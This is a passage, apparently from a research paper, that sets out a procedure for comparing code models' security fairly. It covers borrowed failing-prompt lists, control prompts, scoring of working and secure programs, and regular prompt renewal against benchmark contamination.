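4. Run every target on every list and on the control prompts, with new programs and the same settings.
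5. Report the share of programs that work and are secure, and the share that work but are insecure, for each list separately.
6. Rank the models without using any model's own prompts or those of its relatives.
7. Search for new failing prompts on each target before making any claim about its safety.
8. Replace the prompts regularly.

Ranking two models in step 6 requires at least one list of prompts that came from neither of them. If CodeGen and ChatGPT were the only sources, leaving out each model's own C prompts would give 52% for CodeGen on ChatGPT's list and 49% for ChatGPT on CodeGen's. Those figures are not comparable, because one list may be harder than the other. With four unrelated source models, any two can be compared on the lists from the other two.

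Pairwise comparisons can still produce a cycle, with A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, because each pair uses different lists. In that case the researcher should report that the lists give no clear order. The control prompts are a simpler check because all models receive the same ones and no model's failures influenced their selection. They may be too easy to separate the best models, but if they rank the models in a different order from the failure lists, the source models have probably affected the ranking.

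Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries for a similar reason, although they expect this to require more resources and leave the doubtful cases unresolved. Checking some prompts from each list by hand would help with those cases.

The functional score in step 5 can change the verdict on a security method. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues asked their two test models to review and rewrite their own code, the share of programs that both worked and passed Semgrep fell from 20% to 8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22% to 12% for Seed-Coder-8B, although security alone improved. Tests are better than personal judgment for deciding whether a program works. When three experienced programmers assessed 30 programs from this study, one judged that 3 did not work and another judged that 24 did not.

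The search in step 7 is meant to find flaws that the borrowed prompts did not expose, especially types of flaw they did not expose at all. It should use the same number of attempts for every target. The researcher should leave its results out of the ranking, because the search may suit some models better than others.

Replacing the prompts regularly matters because developers can train on published prompts, or on prompts of the same form, as PurpCode's training illustrates. Hajipour and colleagues planned to renew their prompts for this reason. Replacement need not be expensive. RiskyPy's tasks cost about five US cents each, or roughly five dollars for all 101, but this excludes hand-checking and the security tests that the procedure above requires.

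New prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in a model's score could be due to the prompts rather than the model. Running a few open models with fixed parameters on both sets would show the difference in difficulty. Open models suit this better than commercial ones, which their owners can withdraw, as happened with the version of ChatGPT in the original transfer test. If a new model does much better on the old prompts than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the old test.
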